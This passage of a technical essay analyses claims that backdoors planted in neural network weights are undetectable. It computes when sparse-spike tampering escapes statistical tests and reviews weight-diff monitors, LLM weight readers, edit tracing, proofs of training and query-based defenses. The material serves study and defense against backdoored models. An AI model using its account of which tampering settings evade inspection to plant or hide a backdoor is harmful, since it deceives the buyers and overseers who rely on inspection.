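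The theorem also doesn't cover any other change to the network, unless an honest supplier would have made the same change. If a supplier adjusts a later layer by hand, that adjustment might be easy to detect even though the spike is not. But if honest and dishonest suppliers both round their weights to 16 bits, the rounding can't help a fast test, because the tester could have done the rounding.

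This premise is therefore plausible only for a supplier who follows the planted distribution exactly and changes nothing else. The supplier has some incentive to do so, because the proof does not cover any departure, but doing so severely limits what the tampering can achieve.

### The stated range of θ

The theorem for ReLU networks allows θ to be any constant up to 1 when k = d^α and α is at most 1/2. This range is too wide. For n proportional to d, the computational threshold for sparse spikes is about k/√n, which scales as d^(α−1/2). If α is below 1/2, this threshold tends to zero as d grows, so any constant θ ends up far above it.

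Diagonal thresholding, which reads each weight once and compares only the variances of individual coordinates, is enough to find such a spike. Take d = n = 10⁶ and α = 1/4, so that k is about 31. By the rule k√(log d/n), the weakest spike this test detects has θ of about 0.12. The rule omits a constant factor, and bringing both error rates down to 5% requires θ of about 0.18. A spike with θ = 1 raises the variance of each marked coordinate by 1/31, or about 23 standard errors, while the largest chance deviation among a million clean coordinates is about five standard errors.

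The next table keeps α the same and varies the size. The third column sets the constant in the statistical threshold to 2, as the search calculation suggested. The fourth column comes from the sinh equation for the best function of the covariance entries.

| d = n | k | Statistical threshold | Best function of the entries | Coordinate variances, 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
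| 10⁶ | 31 | 0.036 | 0.086 | 0.18 |
| 10⁸ | 100 | 0.0074 | 0.031 | 0.060 |

Each time d grows by a factor of 100, the smallest θ that coordinate variances can detect falls by a factor of about three. A supplier who kept θ at 0.5 would barely escape this test at d = 10⁴ but would easily be caught at d = 10⁸. A larger problem size therefore makes detection easier, whereas in cryptography it is supposed to make an attack harder.

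The claim also fails at the endpoint α = 1/2. When k = √d and n = d, the thresholds of the simple tests are constants, so these tests miss a small constant θ. But Novikov's algorithm can lower the threshold by any constant factor in polynomial time, so every constant θ is detectable by the theorem's standard.

The mistake seems to lie in how the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues uses Brennan and Bresler's hardness results. For spikes narrower than √n, those results hold only up to the computational threshold. They come close to covering a constant θ only for wider spikes, and even there θ must tend slowly to zero.

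Since "at most a constant" also includes values of θ that shrink as d grows, part of the stated range is sound. A version that fits the known algorithms and the reductions, for n proportional to d, would be:

- **For α below 1/2:** θ is at most d^(α−1/2−ε), for some fixed ε > 0.
- **For α above 1/2:** θ tends to zero, though it can do so as slowly as one over a power of log d.

In both cases the conclusion would be that every fast test has an advantage that tends to zero, if the planted clique conjecture holds. (For some of these parameters, the reductions use the slightly looser model in which k and θ vary a little.)

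Choudhary and colleagues partly make this correction. Their assumption again sets k to d^α with α up to 1/2, but it requires θ to be much smaller than k√(log d/n). When α is below 1/2 and n is proportional to d, this bound does shrink as d grows. At α = 1/2 it is still slightly too loose. The bound then equals √(d/n) times √(log d), and since log d grows without limit, "much smaller" allows a θ of, for example, twice √(d/n), which the eigenvalue test detects. This case matters because Choudhary and colleagues set k to about √d in their experiments.

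### A fainter spike has less effect

A supplier can always get into the hard region by lowering θ, but the spike then has less influence on what the network does.

In the ReLU network, the effect is simple to calculate. For an input x, the sum that each neuron computes is a normal random number with mean zero and variance

|x|² + θ(v·x)².

The average output of the neurons is about 0.4 times the square root of this. For an ordinary input, (v·x)² is around |x|²/d, so the spike changes the output by a factor of about 1 + θ/(2d). This change has to be small for the tampering to stay hidden, because a spike that visibly changed the outputs on ordinary inputs would give the inspector a fast test.

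The spike has its largest effect on an input that points exactly along v, where it multiplies the output by √(1 + θ), a 41% increase when θ = 1. At d = 10⁶, θ has to be under 0.086 to stay below the detection threshold of the best function of the covariance entries in the table above, which limits the increase to about 4%. At d = 10⁸, the limit is about 1.6%.

A 4% increase in output can still change a classification. With a million neurons, the outputs for different ordinary inputs of the same length vary by only about 0.15%, so a network whose cutoff lies among them would be sensitive to small shifts. Clean networks have this sensitivity too. Their output is proportional to the length of the input, so anyone can raise it by 4% by making the input 4% longer. If the spike is faint enough to hide, knowing v therefore gives the supplier little advantage over other people, at least when input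 length isn't fixed.

The same problem affects the theorem's conclusion. For inputs of length 1, it allows the key holder to make changes longer than 1/θ, or more than ten times the length of the input when θ = 0.1. Almost any change of that size would increase a clean network's output about tenfold, and the spike adds at most another 5%. So the classification would probably flip with or without the tampering.

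Bogdanov and colleagues make the related criticism that the original paper doesn't analyse whether someone without the key could manipulate the network just as well. For the cosine network, they report that an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the key holder. This is consistent with the undetectability theorem for that network, which concerns only whether the tampered weights look clean. But it means that an undetectable change to the weights isn't necessarily useful.

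A deeper network could in principle amplify a small difference in its first layer until that difference determines the output. If honest training happened to produce the amplification, the proof would still apply, but the supplier would be relying on luck. If the supplier builds the amplification in, the later layers contain changes that the sparse spike theorem doesn't cover. It is therefore hard to see how the supplier could get both a strong effect and the theorem's full protection from a faint spike alone.

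### Published settings for image classifiers

The settings that Choudhary and colleagues publish for pre-trained classifiers show how far a working attack can be from the hard region. For one of their architectures, ResNet-18, the altered layer has d = 512 inputs and the spike has k = 22 nonzero coordinates. On two of the three datasets there are ten classes, and the attack alters ten weight vectors, so n = 10. The bound in their hardness assumption is then

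k√(log d/n) = 22 · √(6.24/10) ≈ 17.

They report values of θ/k between 419 and 1,164. With k = 22, θ is between about 9,200 and 25,600, so even the smallest value is more than 500 times the bound. For their vision transformers, with d = 384 and k = 19, the smallest θ is about 6,400, and the bound for ten vectors is about 15.

Their theorem treats the original weights as known to the tester, so an inspector who knows them can subtract them. With a clean noisy copy, the ten differences are pure noise. The formula for the edge of the bulk puts the largest eigenvalue of their sample covariance matrix at about 67 times the noise variance, and its direction accounts for about 13% of the total squared difference. With a tampered network and θ = 9,200, the largest eigenvalue is around 9,300 times the noise variance, and its direction accounts for about 95% of the total. Ordinary PCA would reveal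 the spike, and its leading direction would be almost exactly v. The percentages don't depend on the noise level, so the inspector wouldn't need to know it.

The theorem's asymptotic condition constrains how θ grows along an infinite sequence of ever larger networks, so three finite networks can neither satisfy nor violate it. Choudhary and colleagues argue that their settings are compatible with the theorem because θ/k shows no systematic increase with d across their three architectures, but that observation cannot establish whether the condition holds. At a finite size, one can check whether a known test works, and a known test does work for these settings.

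Their experiments don't reveal this, because all three detection methods they tried are designed to reconstruct an input pattern that triggers the misbehaviour. None of them tests for a spike in the difference from the original weights. The methods' average advantage of 0.12 is therefore evidence about those methods and not about fast tests in general.

The argument so far doesn't settle whether an inspector without the original weights could identify the spike. That inspector would have to separate the spike from everything the network learned, with only ten vectors to work from. This may be hard, but the difficulty wouldn't follow from the theorem, because θ is far outside the range it covers.

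### How strong the hardness has to be

Earlier sections gave good evidence for the planted clique conjecture. We still need to determine whether the conjecture, if true, is strong enough to justify calling the tampering "undetectable".

Goldwasser and colleagues define undetectability as computational indistinguishability, which requires every fast test to have a negligible advantage, but they assume only that no fast algorithm solves the planted clique problem. An algorithm that did slightly better than guessing would be consistent with that assumption but not with their conclusion. Brennan and Bresler use a stronger form of the conjecture, but it implies only that the advantage tends to zero, not that it is negligible, as Eggen and colleagues also note.

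A better assumption could not close this gap for any spike that the planter could detect in a single layer, because summing all the squared weights already has a non-negligible advantage against such a spike, as calculated in an earlier section.

The weaker conclusion, that the advantage tends to zero, can still be true for the corrected range of θ, but how much protection it gives depends on how many networks are tested. Suppose d = n = 10⁶, k = 31 and θ = 0.05, which is between the values in the table above for the statistical threshold and the best function of the entries. The sum of squares then has an advantage of about 0.014. That is too small to help a buyer with one network, but a regulator who pooled several thousand from the same supplier could decide whether they had been tampered with.

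The theorem also gives no figure for a particular layer. Choudhary and colleagues point out that replacing "tends to zero" with an explicit function of d would require an explicit rate in the planted clique conjecture, which doesn't have one. The calculations in earlier sections are therefore a better guide than the theorem for a layer of a given size.

### Deciding from the weights alone

In Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem for ReLU networks, the inspector sees every weight and all the training data. The result holds even if the supplier also hands over the random numbers used in training. Those numbers don't help the inspector because they are the tampered draw, which the supplier can present as honest.

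However, this inspector cannot choose the source of the random numbers and has no trusted copy of the network for comparison. In the image classifier example, detection takes one run of PCA on ten vectors if the inspector has the original weights, but might be infeasible otherwise.

The restriction to weights matters even more for the result of Bogdanov and colleagues, which doesn't depend on a computational gap. They prove that, for networks with a fixed random first layer, a supplier can tamper so that the tampered and clean networks are close in total variation. No test that uses only the weights can then do much better than guessing, however long it runs. For a layer with n neurons and d inputs, the distance is of order √(n/d), up to logarithmic factors. Without those factors, a layer that compresses a million inputs to 100 neurons would limit every such test to an advantage of about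 0.01.

In the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues, a key gives access to pairs of different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. The proof that nobody else can find such pairs quickly assumes that lattice problems are hard. A fast algorithm for lattice problems would end the key holder's exclusive access to these pairs, but the tampering would remain just as invisible in the weights.

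## What a checker can use besides the weights themselves

An inspector often has more to work with than one set of weights. They may have the original model, know how people usually edit models, or control part of the training. The hardness results for the sparse spike apply to an inspector with none of these advantages.

### A trusted copy

If the inspector has a copy of the layer that is certainly clean, and the delivered layer should be identical, the inspector can compare the two weight by weight. With d = n = 10,000, this takes 100 million comparisons, and a single mismatch proves that the weights have changed. The strength of the spike hardly matters, because with k = 100, even θ = 10⁻⁶ changes a typical marked weight by about 0.0001, which is easy to see in a 32-bit number.

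The inspector doesn't need to store the copy. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, usually 256 bits long, and any change to the file gives a different fingerprint. With a good 256-bit hash, the best known way to find two files with the same fingerprint takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. This check therefore also depends on a hardness assumption, but one that protects the inspector.

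Comparing the behaviour of the two networks is a much weaker check. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a second kind of tampering, which makes the network misbehave when its input contains a hidden, valid digital signature. Someone who can run both networks on any input, but can't look inside them, has no fast way to find even one input on which they differ, although comparing the two files would reveal the change immediately.

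A mismatch doesn't show that a change is harmful, since rounding the weights to 16 bits also alters the fingerprint. A match doesn't show that the weights are clean either, because a supplier could draw them from the planted distribution and then publish their fingerprint, and every later check would succeed. The hardness results are therefore irrelevant to changes made after the trusted copy was created, but they still apply to anything already in it.

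### The original of a fine-tuned model

Buyers often receive a model that is supposed to differ from a known original. Fine-tuning adapts an existing model by training it further, and a dishonest supplier can use it to plant a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the input switches on. An inspector who has both models can study the difference

ΔW = W_new − W_original.

For a random layer with an added spike, the subtraction removes all the noise. Row i of ΔW is √θ·gᵢ·v, so any nonzero row reveals the spike. Legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights, and those changes then act as the noise. The hardness results would apply to ΔW if these changes looked like independent normal noise, as Choudhary and colleagues assume, but fine-tuning usually leaves much more structure than that.

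*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this structure to monitor language models. The method splits ΔW into rank-one pieces by singular value decomposition, which orders them from largest to smallest. Each piece has an output direction, its left singular vector. The method takes the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer and measures how closely the model's internal activity lines up with each direction as the model processes text. It flags an input if any alignment falls outside the range of earlier inputs.

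If m harmless inputs arrive in random order, the last one sets a new maximum or minimum along a given direction with probability at most about 2/m, so the false alarm rate across t directions is at most about 2t/m. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the responses to triggered prompts. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the ordinary text used to set the normal ranges. It falsely flagged at most 0.7% of ordinary inputs. These are rates per input, not per model, and the monitor can't find a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the traffic. It also needs the original weights to work reliably. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the new weights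 instead of ΔW, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, inspect a model before anyone uses it by translating the leading directions of ΔW into ranked lists of tokens (words or parts of words). The translation estimates how the later layers turn each direction into output. They planted five backdoors in a four-billion-parameter language model, training one of them in two ways. For each of the six resulting models, they also trained a variant to behave like the original whenever the trigger was absent, which made 12 settings. In 11 of them, the best method ranked a token naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten. Comparing the models' outputs or internal activity on ordinary text worked much less well on the variants, because they show little trace of the backdoor without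 the trigger.

This ranking can be used to compare methods, but it doesn't give a false alarm rate. Computing it requires knowing the target word, whereas a real inspector would see many lists and have to guess which words matter. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent detections were due to ordinary effects of fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

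In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) measured false alarms per model, using fine-tuned versions of a small language model that writes code. The main backdoor makes the generated code send its web requests to a different host. A script compares each version with the original and with a few dozen clean fine-tuned models, then writes an 80-row summary of the tokens the change affects most. A large language model reads the summary and a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, then decides whether to flag the version.

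| Fine-tuned version | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Clean | 7 of 320 |
| Main backdoor, host ending changed to .invalid | 40 of 47 |
| Host ending changed to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Look-alike host name | 11 of 16 |
| Extra web request | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host name changed | 0 of 12 |
| Main backdoor, trained as a small add-on (LoRA) | 0 of 48 |

The reader detected the main backdoor 85% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 2.2%. If one version in a thousand had this backdoor, only about 4% of the flagged versions would be tampered. But the reader's flags did depend on the right evidence. The reader flagged none of the 47 when Bulut deleted the rows that showed the backdoor, and one when the description allowed the change of host.

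The leading singular directions alone were not enough. In three models Bulut examined, the top 16 directions held only 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change to one matrix in a typical layer. Bulut therefore added a table based on the entire change to one part of the last layer. Running the models still worked better. The same reader flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 add-ons when it saw how the two models' outputs differed on six example tasks.

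In an earlier experiment, Bulut let a language model analyse the weights with its own code. When it was given one backdoored and one clean fine-tuned model, it identified the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it judged each model separately, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones.

### Edits of a known form

Some methods change a model without further training. ROME edits a single fact in a language model, such as who is chancellor of Germany, by adding a rank-one matrix r·uᵀ to one weight matrix. The direction u depends on the subject, here Germany, and r depends on the new answer. Neuron i's weights change by rᵢ·u, just as a spike changes them by √θ·gᵢ·v.

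An inspector who has the original matrix can subtract it from the edited one and read off u. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) shows that u is the model's internal representation of the subject, multiplied by the inverse of a covariance matrix. The inspector can undo the multiplication and compare the result with the representations of candidate subjects.

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use the edited matrix without subtracting the original from it. Their tracing method, EditScope, trains other weights of the model on 600 examples with known edits to output the new answer with the edited matrix in place. To reverse an edit, they delete the few largest singular components of the edited matrix, which requires no training and no knowledge of the edit.

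| Model | New answer identified, familiar relations | New answer identified, unfamiliar relations | Original output restored, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 99.7% | 94.5% |
| GPT-J | 97.6% | 94.4% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 91.2% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2% | 87.5% | 62.9% |

Reversing an edit works best where the edit dominates the matrix. In GPT2-XL, the matrix's largest component has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the edit. In Llama 3 the similarity is only 0.20, and the edit is spread over several components.

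The tracing figures cover only edited matrices, so they don't show how often EditScope would return an answer for an unedited one. EditScope also depends indirectly on the original matrix, because it is trained on edited versions of it. To test whether a model has been edited at all, Youssef and colleagues delete different numbers of components and count how many different continuations the model produces for unrelated text. For GPT-J, the average was 2.46 with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. For Llama 3, it was 1.84 and 1.36. They report no false alarm rate, so it is unclear how reliable the test would be on a single model.

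The hardness results don't cover these edits, because the edits alter trained matrices, usually in many coordinates, and are often strong enough to appear among the largest components. Knowing only that a change has rank one wouldn't help an inspector find a faint spike in a random layer, since the hardness results already assume the inspector knows this. Knowing how the direction is linked to the subject does help, because it leaves far fewer directions to check.

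### Why detection successes don't refute the theorem

Refuting a hardness theorem for the sparse spike would require a fast test that separates N(0, I) from N(0, I + θvvᵀ) inside the hard region. None of these studies includes such a test. Their tampered models come from fine-tuning or editing, their clean models have trained weights, and most of their methods use the original model, so even a detector that caught every backdoor in Bulut's experiment would not contradict the theorem.

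The theorem is also no reason to expect such backdoors to be hard to find, because its guarantee covers a supplier who draws the random weights from exactly the right distribution. Many attackers can't do that, because they only poison the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who changes only the training labels can't install a trigger rule that is computationally hard to reconstruct. If m labelled examples are enough to teach a model the rule, a defender with m such examples can run the same training and get a model that also recognises the triggers.

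Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when learning it was as hard as a problem related to learning with errors. The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of triggers and wants to reconstruct the rule. It does not address detecting that a backdoor exists.

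Detection rates are also weak evidence of how well a method will catch unfamiliar tampering. Bulut's method found 14 of 16 backdoors of one kind and none of 12 of another, although both kinds only altered a host name. None of these test sets covers the tampering a supplier could do by following the theorem's construction. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite the existence of undetectable backdoors as a reason no detector can be complete.

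### Control over the randomness

In the theorem for ReLU networks, the supplier tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to prevent this:

- The buyer supplies the random numbers.
- The supplier proves that it sampled them correctly.
- Several servers generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one is honest.

If the first layer stays fixed after the random draw, the buyer can check it by regenerating it. The buyer sends a random 256-bit seed, both sides expand it into weights with the same public generator, and the buyer compares the result with the delivered layer. For d = n = 10,000, the buyer has to generate 100 million normal numbers, which takes seconds. This check rules out a sparse spike of any strength, as well as the tampering of Bogdanov and colleagues, which no test of the weights alone can reliably detect, even with unlimited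 computation. The hardness results no longer matter here because the supplier can't use the planted distribution.

When training changes every layer, the final model has no unchanged layers to compare with the starting weights. The buyer needs evidence that training began from the agreed weights and followed the agreed steps. A cryptographic proof can provide this without revealing the model or the data. The supplier first commits to both by publishing a fingerprint that fixes their values, then proves that each update follows from the one before.

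Proofs of training take a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single run of a finished model, because training is long, often involves randomness, and consists of steps that depend on earlier ones. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), researchers until very recently considered such proofs impractical for large neural networks, and most early work covered simple models such as decision trees.

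Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report proving times for language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only small added matrices, takes 122 to 249 seconds on one data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At this rate, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks. If the same factor applied to full training, proving a one-month run would take about 83 years on the same hardware. For a model with seven billion parameters, proving a single step allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time. Checking a finished proof takes seconds at most.

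Another kind of proof takes less computation but covers only the result of training. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a trainer proves that the committed weights reach a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. The trainer can't swap in other weights or exaggerate the score. Xia and colleagues report that the proof takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, however long the training was. But a tampered model can also reach a good score, so the proof doesn't rule out that the weights came from the planted distribution.

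Other options need much less computation, but the buyer must trust someone or accept weaker evidence. Secure hardware can attest to the training if the buyer trusts its manufacturer. Several providers can repeat the same training and compare results, which works if at least one of them is honest and their hardware produces identical arithmetic results. An auditor can also replay parts of the training from saved checkpoints, but this gives only statistical evidence.

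All these methods verify that the supplier followed an agreed procedure. If the supplier also chooses the data or designs the procedure, a backdoor can enter through either, and a valid proof will only show that the supplier trained on the poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder and leave it open.

### Removing the harm without finding it

A user may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor if they can get safe answers from it either way. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this when the correct answers have a simple mathematical structure. The methods use only queries to the model, not its weights, so they can work even when a spike is hard to detect. The model must be accurate on most inputs, which the user can check on random labelled examples.

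The simplest case is a quantity that is nearly a linear function of d inputs, where the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region. To get a safe answer for an input x*, the user proceeds as follows:

1. Pick two random points on a line through x*, in such a way that each point by itself is evenly distributed over the region.
2. Query the model at both points.
3. Draw the straight line through the two outputs and extend it to x*.
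4. Repeat this several times and take the median.

An attacker may have corrupted the model's answer at x*, but can't predict the random points. Each random point looks like an ordinary input, so the model is probably accurate there. The number of queries doesn't depend on d. The method also needs no labelled examples, while learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of d.

The drawback is that small errors grow. To guarantee an error of at most δ at x*, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20d) on most inputs, which is 200,000 times smaller than δ when d = 10,000. This is because most points in a high-dimensional region lie near its boundary. If the region is a ball of radius 1 centred at x*, a random point is within distance ρ of x* with probability ρᵈ, so for d = 10,000, half of all points are more than 0.9999 from x*. The two points are therefore very close together,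 and a tiny error in either output changes the line's slope enough to cause a large error at x*.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the approach in three directions:

- **Linear functions with harmless noise:** If the noise in the true labels is random and not malicious, errors grow only by a factor of order d^0.9. The attacker also can't push the average answer up or down. This version needs some labelled examples.
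- **Polynomials of degree p:** The user queries p + 1 points on a line and fits a polynomial. Errors grow by a factor of order (dp²)ᵖ, which for d = 10,000 and p = 2 is more than a billion even without constants.
- **Some functions of yes/no inputs:** Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of inputs written as ±1. The theorem requires every nonzero weight to be at least τ in size and every combination of inputs to be equally likely.

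For yes/no inputs, the method uses queries to find which parities have large weights, then discards the model's weights and estimates new ones from labelled examples. An attacker can't hide or add an important parity without making the model too inaccurate. The new model has almost the same distribution whatever backdoor the old one contained. The method covers shallow decision trees, but the delivered model must be extremely accurate. For a tree of depth 10, τ can be as low as 1/512, and the theorem then applies only if the model is wrong on at most one input in about 38 million.

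A simpler remedy is to add random noise to each input and combine the model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues found that this can neutralise a backdoor if the user knows roughly how far backdoored inputs are from ordinary ones. But nearby queries don't help if an attacker corrupts the answers throughout a neighbourhood of x*. The line method avoids this by drawing its points from the whole region.

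No method of this kind can work for all data and still use less computation than retraining. If the correct answers have no structure, the model's answers elsewhere contain no information about the answer at x*. The existing theorems also assume that inputs are evenly distributed, which isn't true of photographs or text. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether broader families of real-world data have suitable structure, and whether a user who can read the weights could do better.
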